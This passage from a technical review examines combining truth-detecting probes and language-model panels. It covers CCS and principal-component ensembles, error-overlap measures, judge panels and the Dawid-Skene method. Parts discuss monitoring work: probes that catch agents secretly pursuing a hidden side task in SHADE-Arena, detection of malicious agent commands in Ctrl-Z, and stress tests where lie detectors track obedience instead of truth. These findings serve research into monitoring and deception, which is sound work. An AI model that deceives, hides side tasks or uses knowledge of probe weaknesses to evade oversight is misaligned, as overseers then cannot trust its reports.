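| 4 | +3 | −1 | 10 of 10 | +1 | +15, −3 |

Probe 3 is wrong about every statement, so when the rule reverses it, it becomes right about every statement. But the other three probes follow the feature, and their combined scores are larger than Probe 3's wherever the feature and the truth disagree. As a result, the ensemble is right on only six of the ten statements.

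The result is worse if the feature agrees with truth on only four statements. Probe 3 then agrees with the ensemble on six statements, so the rule leaves it backwards. The contributions from truth cancel exactly, and the final scores of $+7$ and $-7$ reflect only the feature. In the maths task, the professor's answer is right about half the time, so a few training examples can determine whether a truth-following probe ends up with the correct sign.

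With random probes it is possible to work out where the procedure tends to go. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the differences within contrast pairs, $u$ the ensemble's current direction and $w$ the next random direction. If the differences are roughly normal, the two agree on more than half the examples when

$$w^\top \Sigma u > 0$$

Reversing every probe that fails this test makes the new members point along $\Sigma u$ on average. Repeatedly multiplying by $\Sigma$ is power iteration, a standard way to find the first principal component. A consensus of random probes therefore moves towards the direction of highest variance, and is likely to detect the same salient feature as a single principal-component probe.

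The rule does little for an ensemble of principal components. Scores along different components are uncorrelated on the training set by construction, so a new component will usually agree with the ensemble on close to half of the examples. Its sign then depends largely on chance, or on how the activations depart from a normal distribution.

### Weighting by an easy task

The other scheme replaces consensus with labels from an easier task, judging statements that one number is larger than another. If $A_i$ is member $i$'s AUROC on those statements, its weight is

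$$w_i = \frac{e^{A_i/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/0.1}}$$

Canavan and colleagues subtract 0.5 from each AUROC, but this doesn't change the weights because it cancels in the fraction. A member with an AUROC of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of one at 0.5, so when one member stands out this clearly, the scheme nearly selects it alone. A member at 0.7 gets only 7.4 times the weight of one at 0.5, so a salient component that is at chance on the easy task, but whose scores vary ten times as much as that member's, would still have more influence on the sum.

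All the weights are positive. A member that scores 0.1 on the easy statements ranks them almost perfectly backwards and gets almost no weight, although reversing it would make it as good as a member that scores 0.9. The orientation of a principal component is arbitrary, so with principal components this weighting could discard about half of the informative members.

The easy task also has to favour probes that detect truth beyond that task, since a probe can compare numbers well without separating true political statements from false ones. *The Geometry of Truth*, the source of these number statements, found that one model's truth direction reversed when the statements used "smaller" instead of "larger". Canavan and colleagues added more of that paper's datasets when training a single easy-to-hard probe and got similar preliminary results on the maths task.

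They also trained a single probe to minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the easy one.

### How the ensembles compared with single methods

When the professor gave an opinion, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on the maths task. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when punctuation was added, and within 2 points when the tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

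A loss of 10 points is worse for an ensemble than it appears. The professor is right on about half of the problems, so if the opinion does no harm there, accuracy must drop by about 20 points on the other half. Members that lose accuracy this way make their additional errors on the same half of the problems.

On LIAR, every method followed political leaning when the prompt asked for it. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, only the ensembles of principal components followed correctness more closely than political leaning. This is the clearest success for ensembling in the study, because these ensembles did better than every individual method, not just their average member. But an estimator can follow correctness more closely than political leaning and still be wrong about many statements.

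The success did not carry over to Civil Comments, where toxicity was the more salient property. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the ensembles followed toxicity about as much as sexual explicitness, or more. Only bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which is not an ensemble, avoided this.

When nearly all the Ctrl-Z training sequences were safe, the best method was a single easy-to-hard probe trained only on number comparisons. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70B model, while no other method, including ensembles, exceeded 0.75. The methods that learn from the unlabelled sequences share an imbalanced training set, a source of error that adding ensemble members cannot remove. The easy-to-hard probe never uses that set. Its advantage depended on the model, though. With the 8B model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced training set.

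An imbalance between correct and wrong training solutions does not always hurt the probes. On GSM8K, CCS and the principal-component probe did at least about as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but clearly worse when every solution was correct. The first result is surprising because, when every solution is wrong, a final "true" or "false" is always the wrong verdict if it is "true" and the right one if it is "false", so subtracting the averages should remove information about truth along with information about the final word.

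For the mixture of maths and political opinions, Canavan and colleagues measured relative confidence. If $G$ stands for the scores of the maths solutions and $X$ for an equal mixture of maths and political scores, this is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

A good method gives maths solutions very high or very low scores and political opinions scores near the middle, which brings the ratio close to 1. The ratio is 0.8 if both kinds have the same average score but the political scores have half the spread, and 0.5 if the two distributions are identical. Every method without full labels scored below 0.6, including the ensembles. CCS separated maths from politics instead of right from wrong. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in a post about the paper that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal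 answers as correct. The ensemble of principal components weighted by the easy task did not rank the maths solutions well.

| Dataset | Ensembles | Best single rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIAR, prompt asks for correctness | Principal-component ensembles followed correctness more than politics | All followed politics more |
| Civil Comments, prompt asks for sexual explicitness | Followed toxicity about as much or more | Bootstrapped prompting followed explicitness more |
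| Ctrl-Z, 99% or 100% safe training set, 70B model | AUROC of 0.75 or less | Easy-to-hard probe, 0.87 |
| Maths mixed with political opinions | Relative confidence below 0.6 | Also below 0.6 |

A different method is best in each of the first three rows. A user who had read only the LIAR result would choose an ensemble of principal components, which does worse than a single probe on Ctrl-Z.

### Why having one good member is not enough

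People who build these ensembles hope that at least one member tracks truth. Condorcet's theorem and related theorems assume something much stronger, that members are right more often than wrong on average. An ensemble that meets only the weaker condition can fail even if its members' errors are independent.

Suppose that one of 128 members scores every true statement $+1$ and every false one $-1$. The other 127 are unrelated to truth and to one another, and their scores have the same variance. The sum of all 128 scores is then the correct answer plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{127} \approx 11.3$. If the noise is roughly normal, the sum has the right sign with probability

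$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{11.3}\right) \approx 53.5\%$$

A majority vote does equally badly. The best member is right every time, but it has only one of the 128 votes. This is a favourable case, because the other members share no salient feature.

The calculation may also explain a result from Canavan and colleagues. They worried that members with high-variance scores would dominate their ensembles, so they rescaled every member's scores to have equal variance, but this made performance worse on the maths task with the professor's opinion. The later principal components have little variance and probably carry little usable information about truth. Rescaling gives them as much influence as the leading ones, which moves the ensemble closer to the case of one useful member among many useless ones. Canavan and colleagues also tried Cluster-Norm, which adjusts the activations to suppress salient features,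 but it did not appreciably help CCS or the principal-component probe on the same task.

If only one member is right, the user has to find it and discard the rest, which in principle takes few labels. Each of the 128 members has two possible orientations, giving 256 candidates, and each labelled statement rules out about half of those that are unrelated to truth. After 15 labels, the chance that any such candidate has matched every label is below 1%. Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, similarly hoped that truth would be one of only a few truth-like features in a model and that a small amount of extra information would identify it.

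Salient features make this harder because they are often related to truth. If a candidate follows a feature that agrees with truth on 80% of statements, it has a 3.5% chance of matching all 15 labels. If the feature agrees with truth on 98% of statements, the chance is 74%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that many different linear probes reach high accuracy. When several candidates do well on the labelled statements, a few more labels may not separate them, and they can still disagree on the hard statements the user cares about.

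In their post, Canavan and colleagues describe this kind of selection as one way to combine the two approaches. It finds candidates on the hard task without labels, then uses labels from an easy task to pick the truthful one. Their easy-task weighting is a softer version that keeps every candidate in the sum, so it gives only indirect evidence about how well picking a single candidate would work.

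### How far the results can be trusted

The experiments used labels in two places where a real user would have none. One is the AUROC rule that sets the orientation of the fully unsupervised methods. With 100 true and 100 false test statements, a score unrelated to truth would average an AUROC of about 0.53 under this rule instead of 0.50. The effect is much larger for an ensemble that tracks a feature negatively correlated with truth, since the rule turns an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70. Methods that take their orientation from the easy task do not get this boost, so the comparison slightly favours consensus weighting over easy-task weighting.

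Canavan and colleagues also chose to read the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems. This favours CCS, and an ensemble might have done better on another layer.

The models are small by current standards. All the results about salient features come from the 8B model, and the jump from 0.67 to 0.87 on Ctrl-Z suggests that size can change which method performs best. Larger models could represent truth more prominently, but they could also do the same for a professor's opinion or a political viewpoint, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

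In the Ctrl-Z data that Canavan and colleagues assembled, 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did. A probe could therefore partly separate the two by recognising the weaker model's style. In their post, they also blame salient features such as answer length for the poor results of unsupervised methods even with balanced training data.

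Finally, every ensemble consisted only of linear probes on the same activations. None included prompting, although probes and prompting did well on different datasets. The failures are strong evidence against pooling many directions from one layer, but weaker evidence against combining methods that differ more.

### Other tests of combined probes

Probes that detect lies or deception provide related evidence, because combining them poses a similar problem even though researchers train most of them with labels. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They used the probes to catch language-model agents secretly working on a second task in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computing jobs. After each action, they added a question such as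 "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score after "Yes" with its score after "No".

Two of the designs are ensembles that train a separate probe on each of six layers, drop the probes that barely fit the training data, and average the rest. The other two take all six layers together as input. The four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another on most of the larger models, but the gap was wider on Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model.

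| Design | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- |
| Average of linear probes, one per layer | 0.89 |
| Average of small neural networks, one per layer | 0.94 |
| Either design that reads the layers together | 0.98 |

A probe that reads the layers together can use relationships between them that are lost when each layer is scored separately and the scores are averaged. But the joint probes also read the whole final exchange, while the averaged probes read only one token of the conversation, so some of the gain may come from the extra text. The table also doesn't show whether an average beat the best single layer in it, because both designs use all six layers.

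The joint probes also did better on a task where a hint had led the model to an answer it would not otherwise have given. On false statements about politically sensitive topics in China, all four designs scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so combining layers could not have improved those scores much.

Varying the layer may not be the best way to get different errors. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than the choice of layer, training data or method of pooling tokens. Differences in performance don't show how much the probes' errors overlap, but if prompts also matter most for which statements a probe gets wrong, ensembles that vary only directions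 or layers leave out the main source of variety.

An even more varied ensemble could use different kinds of evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates four lie detectors: a language model that reads the subject model's written reasoning, two activation probes, and a classifier based on the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions. All four worked better on more capable subject models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This shared trend does not show whether the detectors miss the same lies.

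*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that separately developed probes can have related faults. It tests eight probes from earlier work on data where truth conflicts with another property. In one test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that has learned to detect instruction-following will score the wrong answer higher. Another test makes false answers more probable by showing the model examples in which a scoring rule rewards them. In a third, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief.

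All eight probes failed at least one test, and many strongly tracked obedience or how probable the response was. Combining two probes could help if one fails only on obedience and the other only on probability, but if both track obedience, their average will too. Von Klinski and colleagues got a better result by changing the training data. They trained a single linear probe on elementary facts, including correct and incorrect answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests.

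## How much language models' errors overlap

Estimators built on several different models may make more varied errors than probes on one model, which all read the same activations, but only if the models get different questions wrong. Researchers have tested whether they do on thousands of questions with known answers, usually by prompting the models rather than probing them.

### Measures of overlap

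A researcher who knows the right answers can sort two members' results into four counts. In this example, each member is right on 80 of 100 questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

Let $R$ be the number of questions that both members get right, $W$ the number that both get wrong, $a$ the number that only A gets right, $b$ the number that only B gets right, and $N$ the total. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared several measures built from these counts. The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which exactly one member is right, and the double fault is the share on which both are wrong:

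$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{a+b}{N} = 0.20, \qquad \text{double fault} = \frac{W}{N} = 0.10$$

Independent members with the same accuracy would have a disagreement rate of 0.32 and a double fault of 0.04. The Q statistic and the error correlation $\rho$ are both 0 for independent members. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two members' error rates, the formulas are

$$Q = \frac{RW - ab}{RW + ab} = 0.75$$

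$$\rho = \frac{W/N - e_A e_B}{\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_B(1-e_B)}} = \frac{0.10 - 0.04}{0.16} = 0.375$$

Q is always at least as far from zero as the correlation. It reaches 1 whenever one member misses every question the other misses. For example, if A misses 10 questions and B misses the same 10 plus 30 more, Q is 1 but the correlation is only 0.41.

On yes-or-no questions, a user can measure the disagreement rate without labels, because two different answers mean exactly one member is right. The other three measures need labels, because two members that give the same answer may both be right or both be wrong.

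When a question has more than two possible answers, two truth estimators can be wrong in different ways. Agreement when both err is the share of the questions both get wrong on which they give the same wrong answer. If A and B both get ten questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on six of them, it is 60%. If each picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, it would be one third on average. On yes-or-no questions it is always 100%, so it can't distinguish one pair of estimators from another.

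Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined these ideas in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that two models give to option $o$, their observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{questions}}\;\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

which is how often they would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance depends on $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities they give to the right option. With $K$ options per question,

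$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose A and B always answer with certainty and each question has four options. They give the same right answer on 70% of questions and the same wrong answer on 6%, so they agree on 76%. Chance agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653$, so $\kappa$ is 0.31. If their answers also matched on all of the 10% of questions that both get wrong, $\kappa$ would be 0.42.

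CAPA depends on the models' confidence as well as their errors. Two copies of a model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right answer on every yes-or-no question have $c_{\text{obs}} = c_{\text{exp}} = 0.68$, so their $\kappa$ is 0 even though they are identical. Goel and colleagues checked their main results with other measures and found the same trends.

### How well diversity predicts accuracy

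Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether ten diversity measures predict how much a majority vote gains over the ensemble's best member. In simulated ensembles with equally accurate members and about the same dependence between every pair, each measure's rank correlation with this gain was above 0.93 in absolute value.

The prediction became much weaker when some pairs could be more alike than others. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways in which three members could each be right on 18 of 30 questions, and most of the rank correlations fell to about 0.5. In one of these patterns, the average error correlation is −0.06, slightly better than independence, but the vote is right on only 17 questions, one fewer than each member. Two of the members share eight of their 12 errors and outvote the third on all eight. The correlation between these two members' errors is 0.44, but the average is low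 because the third member mostly errs on other questions.

They then trained real classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours. Each of the 14,700 ensembles had three members that used different subsets of ten measurements. The rank correlations between the diversity measures and the gain from voting were between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value. Ensembles with more joint errors, as measured by the double fault, gained slightly more from voting, which is the opposite of what one would hope. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that these measures had no useful predictive value here. They also note that the gains were small and therefore hard to predict.

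The double fault did better in other experiments that used it to predict the vote's accuracy rather than its gain over the best member. Shipp and Kuncheva had found much the same on two other datasets. This didn't surprise them, because a measure that counts joint errors partly measures accuracy. Picking the ensemble with the lowest double fault may therefore amount to picking accurate members, which requires labels.

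### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models in three settings. The first two use the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. In the third setting, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

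On HELM, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, so a user who picked one from each company could have counted the same errors twice.

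Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find what predicts agreement when two models both err. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. Accuracy also predicted agreement, even with these factors held fixed. On HELM, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average agreed with an average model about 5.5 points more often than two average models agreed with each other.

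Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors on both question sets. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

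The results of *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seem to contradict this, but they may only reflect how often each model failed. Among the 12 models tested on commonsense questions, the weaker open-weight models overlapped the most, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. The paper measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions that both models fail divided by the number that at least one fails. This measure rises with the error rate even when errors are independent. Two independent models that each fail on 80% of questions have a similarity of 0.67, while two that each fail on 10% have a similarity of 0.05.

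### What the overlap does to judging and training

Developers often use one language model to grade another. If the grader has no answer key, it will accept any wrong answer that matches its own. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by treating one model's answers as the key. The grader overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

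Goel and colleagues tested whether the bias extends to models that are merely similar to the judge. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama answered more of the multiple-choice versions correctly (51% against 41%). The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84 across judges. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another and deserve high scores. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

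Differences between models can also be useful in training. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels the examples and a larger model learns from those labels. Goel and colleagues tested this method with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the large models started at 75.1% accuracy and the small models were at 79.2%. Training on the small models' labels raised the large models to 82.5%. The large model can outperform the small one because it combines the labels with what it had already learned, much as an ensemble of the two would.

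The gains were larger on tasks where the supervisor and student made less similar errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. A student trained on correct labels reached 86.3% accuracy. Either this student or the small supervisor was right on 89.2% of questions, so the supervisor correctly answered some questions that the student got wrong.

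### Panels that lose to their best member

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the loss from overlapping errors among nine models that seven companies released in 2024 and 2025. On the main dataset, MNLI, the models decided whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. SNLI is a similar dataset with different texts. In AlphaNLI, the models chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two chatbot replies. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. For the first three, the right answer was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators.

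The average error correlation on MNLI was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Kohli also simulated what the panel would have scored if each judge had kept its own error rates but erred independently.

| Dataset | Effective number of votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
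| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. On the other 22 of the 51 items, they split their votes between two wrong labels, so a user would have seen some disagreement.

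Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. The effective number of votes fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, and to 1.94 when the judges were asked to reason step by step. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate. Weighting the votes by accuracies estimated from labels changed the result by at most 0.2 percentage points on any dataset.

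*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. These models are newer on the whole, and their accuracies vary more, from 57.7% to 90.5%. Their majority vote was 84.3% accurate, while a majority vote of independent voters with the same accuracies would have been at least 98% accurate. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

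### The all-wrong rate as a ceiling

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so no method could have scored more than that by picking one of their answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) states this limit in general. Let $\beta$ be the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member errs. A vote, weighted or not, always outputs some member's answer, and so does a router, which sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. On an all-wrong question, every available answer is wrong, so

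$$\text{accuracy} \leq 1 - \beta$$

The largest possible gain over the best member is that member's error rate minus $\beta$. This limit applies to averaging the scores of truth estimators, provided that no weight is negative, because if every score is on the wrong side of the threshold, so is their average. It does not apply to a method that can write a new answer.

Chen measured $\beta$ on a pool of up to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

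| Task | Models | Questions | All wrong | Best single model | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

The counts of all-wrong questions are small, so the rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for maths runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

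An ensemble with a high ceiling may not be able to reach it. Chen trained or prompted four routers to choose among 15 models on easier questions. The best captured about 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero, and one chose the strongest model every time. The question alone gave little indication of which model would be right when the good ones disagreed.

The ceiling for the science questions is high partly because, when enough models guess among four options, one will usually be right by luck. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, had 18 models write their own answers, and used a panel of five language models to grade them. The all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model got wrong, rose from about zero to 12.7%. It ranged from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how strictly the panel had to agree. Some of the increase may come from using fewer models,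 since removing models can raise the rate but not lower it.

Guessing matters even more when there are only two answers. Thirty members guessing independently would all be wrong on fewer than one statement in a billion. A pool of 128 random probes may therefore have a ceiling near 100% even though hardly any of them track truth. A low all-wrong rate is thus weak evidence that combining truth estimators will work, though a high one is a clear warning.

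### Two kinds of correlation

Measuring $\beta$ directly takes many labelled questions. It can instead be predicted from the correlation between pairs of models, but the prediction also needs an assumption about how errors cluster, as the three-member patterns with equal correlations showed. For this assumption, Chen used the Gaussian copula, as Turkmen and colleagues had.

The copula needs the correlation between hidden scores, which statisticians call the tetrachoric correlation when they estimate it from right and wrong answers. Many researchers instead report the ordinary Pearson correlation between error indicators. Chen warns that confusing the two can create a large false effect, and admits making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. These are the predictions for the 67 models on maths, where the observed all-wrong rate was 5.2%.

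| Value used as the latent correlation | Predicted all-wrong rate | Observed rate divided by prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.53, the Pearson correlation between errors | 0.16% | 32 |
| 0.78, the latent correlation | 2.1% | 2.5 |

With the correct value, the models still failed together about 2.5 times as often as predicted (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair of models its own latent correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. A different copula, which allows more joint failures at the extreme, predicted 2.6%. On the programming problems, the observed rate was 3.1 times the prediction (interval 1.5 to 6.2).

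Chen explains the excess with a model in which all members fail together on a share $\pi$ of questions and otherwise err independently with probability $\alpha_0$. The all-wrong rate for $m$ members is then

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m$$

As the pool grows, this falls to $\pi$ but not below it. In the Gaussian copula, the predicted rate keeps falling towards zero because each member has some chance of being right on even the hardest question. A copula fitted to pairs is therefore correct for two members but underestimates the rate by more as members are added. Chen saw this in random subsets of the 67 models, where the ratio rose from 1.0 for two models to 2.5 for all of them. That may be why Turkmen and colleagues, with only 12 models and yes-or-no questions, found that the copula fitted well.

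Some of the joint failures could be grading errors. Chen's program compared each final answer with a key, so a faulty key or an unusual format could make every model look wrong. An earlier grading program had scored one verbose model 26 percentage points too low. Chen also left out versions of the models built for long reasoning, which people would normally use for difficult maths and which may have a lower all-wrong rate.

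### Hard questions and shared misconceptions

Two models can miss the same question because it is hard or because they share a misconception, and either cause can produce the same error correlation. In the first column below, all members answer the same 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and guess independently on the rest. In the second, a shared misconception makes them all wrong on 8.6% of questions, and on the others each is right 87.5% of the time, independently.

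| | Hard questions | Shared misconception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each member | 80% | 80% |
| Error correlation | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Accuracy of a very large majority vote | 80% | 91.4% |
| Nine members unanimous and wrong | 0.1% | 8.6% |

The vote does better in the second column because it removes the independent errors, whereas pooling guesses gains nothing. But when members are guessing, a user can tell which verdicts to distrust because the members disagree, while members with a shared misconception agree completely on the questions they get wrong.

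Repeated samples from a single model show how far differences between questions alone can correlate errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, treat the samples as independent once the question is fixed. If $p_k$ is the chance that one sample is right on question $k$ and $\bar p$ is its average, the error correlation across questions is

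$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

For yes-or-no questions, they also show that voting over any large number of samples can change accuracy by at most $2\bar p(1-\bar p)(1-\rho)$. A model with an average accuracy of $\bar p = 0.8$ and an error correlation of $\rho = 0.8$ between samples can therefore gain or lose at most 6.4 percentage points. In their experiments on GSM8K, 13 small models had to answer before explaining. On average, drawing 30 samples raised the chance that at least one was right from 34.3% to 54.4%, but voting barely raised accuracy.

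Kohli tried to separate the two causes across different models. The simulation of independent judges already allowed for three levels of difficulty, based on how much human annotators disagreed. On MNLI, these levels explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent errors would give. Ten levels explained 13.5%, and across the datasets between 66% and 87% remained unexplained. These figures probably understate the role of difficulty, since Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty correlate weakly with difficulty for models.

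Wrong answers are more informative when a question has several wrong options. Models that guess should scatter across those options, so the 60% agreement Kim and colleagues found suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the overlap. But one wrong option may also be more plausible than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by calculating how often models outside the pair being compared choose each wrong answer to a question. It counts only agreement above that level as similarity between the two models. This correction helps identify which models are most alike, but it leaves out the worst case for a user who wants the right answer, which is a wrong option that every model tends to choose.

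Shared errors have a mixture of causes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer that was marked wrong for 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six answers were correct but in a format that the grading did not recognise. The other four came from shared conventions. In one, all the models gave an energy per mole where the key had the same quantity per gram. All 15 models failed five of the Colombian law questions. Two of these had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tend to avoid; one depended on a document missing from the prompt; one was ambiguous; and one concerned a disputed doctrine.

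Many of the 51 items that all of Kohli's judges got wrong were similarly open to dispute. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the official answer. But the judges were also biased toward seeing contradictions. About half of their errors on these items were labeling something a contradiction when it wasn't, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the dataset.

Faulty answer keys do not seem to explain most of the overlap. In their study of rough numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong reference value. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same 6 of 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each also tended to give it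 consistently when asked repeatedly, so neither repeating the question nor comparing the two models would have exposed the error.

### The case for panels

Panels look much better against their average member than against their best one. In Kohli's figures, the nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel's 72.0%. The 15 models in the Colombian study averaged 74.6%, nearly ten points below their vote. The vote also beat 11 of the 15 individually, so a user without labels who picked a model at random would have had only a 4 in 15 chance of doing better. Kohli points out that earlier work supporting panels of judges compared them with the average judge, so its results do not conflict with Kohli's.

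Mixed panels do worst when their members differ widely in accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. The majority vote was less accurate than the panel's best member, by an average of ten percentage points on the harder of two question sets and two points on the easier one. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that on maths and multiple-choice questions, mixed panels beat their average member but not their strongest. On rough numerical estimates, however, a panel of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each did better than its members.

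When models are about equally accurate, combining answers from different models can be better than asking one model repeatedly. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on a hard multiple-choice set. The correlation between their errors was 0.42, compared with 0.80 between repeated samples from the best model. Three answers from different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across the 60 ways Chen divided the data. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was 0.59, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Chen used labels to find models of similar quality. A user who guesses wrongly about which models are comparable could end up with a group that does worse than its best model alone.

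## Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Users normally need labels to measure each member's accuracy for a weighted vote, but the votes also contain some information about accuracy. Two members that are usually right must usually agree, while a member that answers at random agrees with any other about half the time. Users can therefore calculate each member's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, as long as truth is the only reason members agree. If members also agree because they follow the same salient feature, this calculation can rank the least accurate members highest.

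### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. They assumed conditional independence and described each member by its sensitivity $\psi$, the share of true statements it calls true, and its specificity $\eta$, the share of false statements it calls false. By Bayes' rule, a "true" vote multiplies the odds that the statement is true by $\psi/(1-\eta)$, and a "false" vote multiplies them by $(1-\psi)/\eta$. For example, if a member votes "true" on 90% of true statements and 60% of false ones, its "false" votes are much more informative than its "true" votes, because a "false" vote multiplies the odds by 0.25 and a "true" vote multiplies them by only 1.5.

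With labels, a user could calculate every $\psi$ and $\eta$, and with every $\psi$ and $\eta$, a user could estimate the labels. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they alternated between the two. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, describe the procedure, which statisticians call expectation maximization (EM):

1. Guess the label of every statement, usually by majority vote.
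2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each member's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these numbers to calculate the probability that each statement is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

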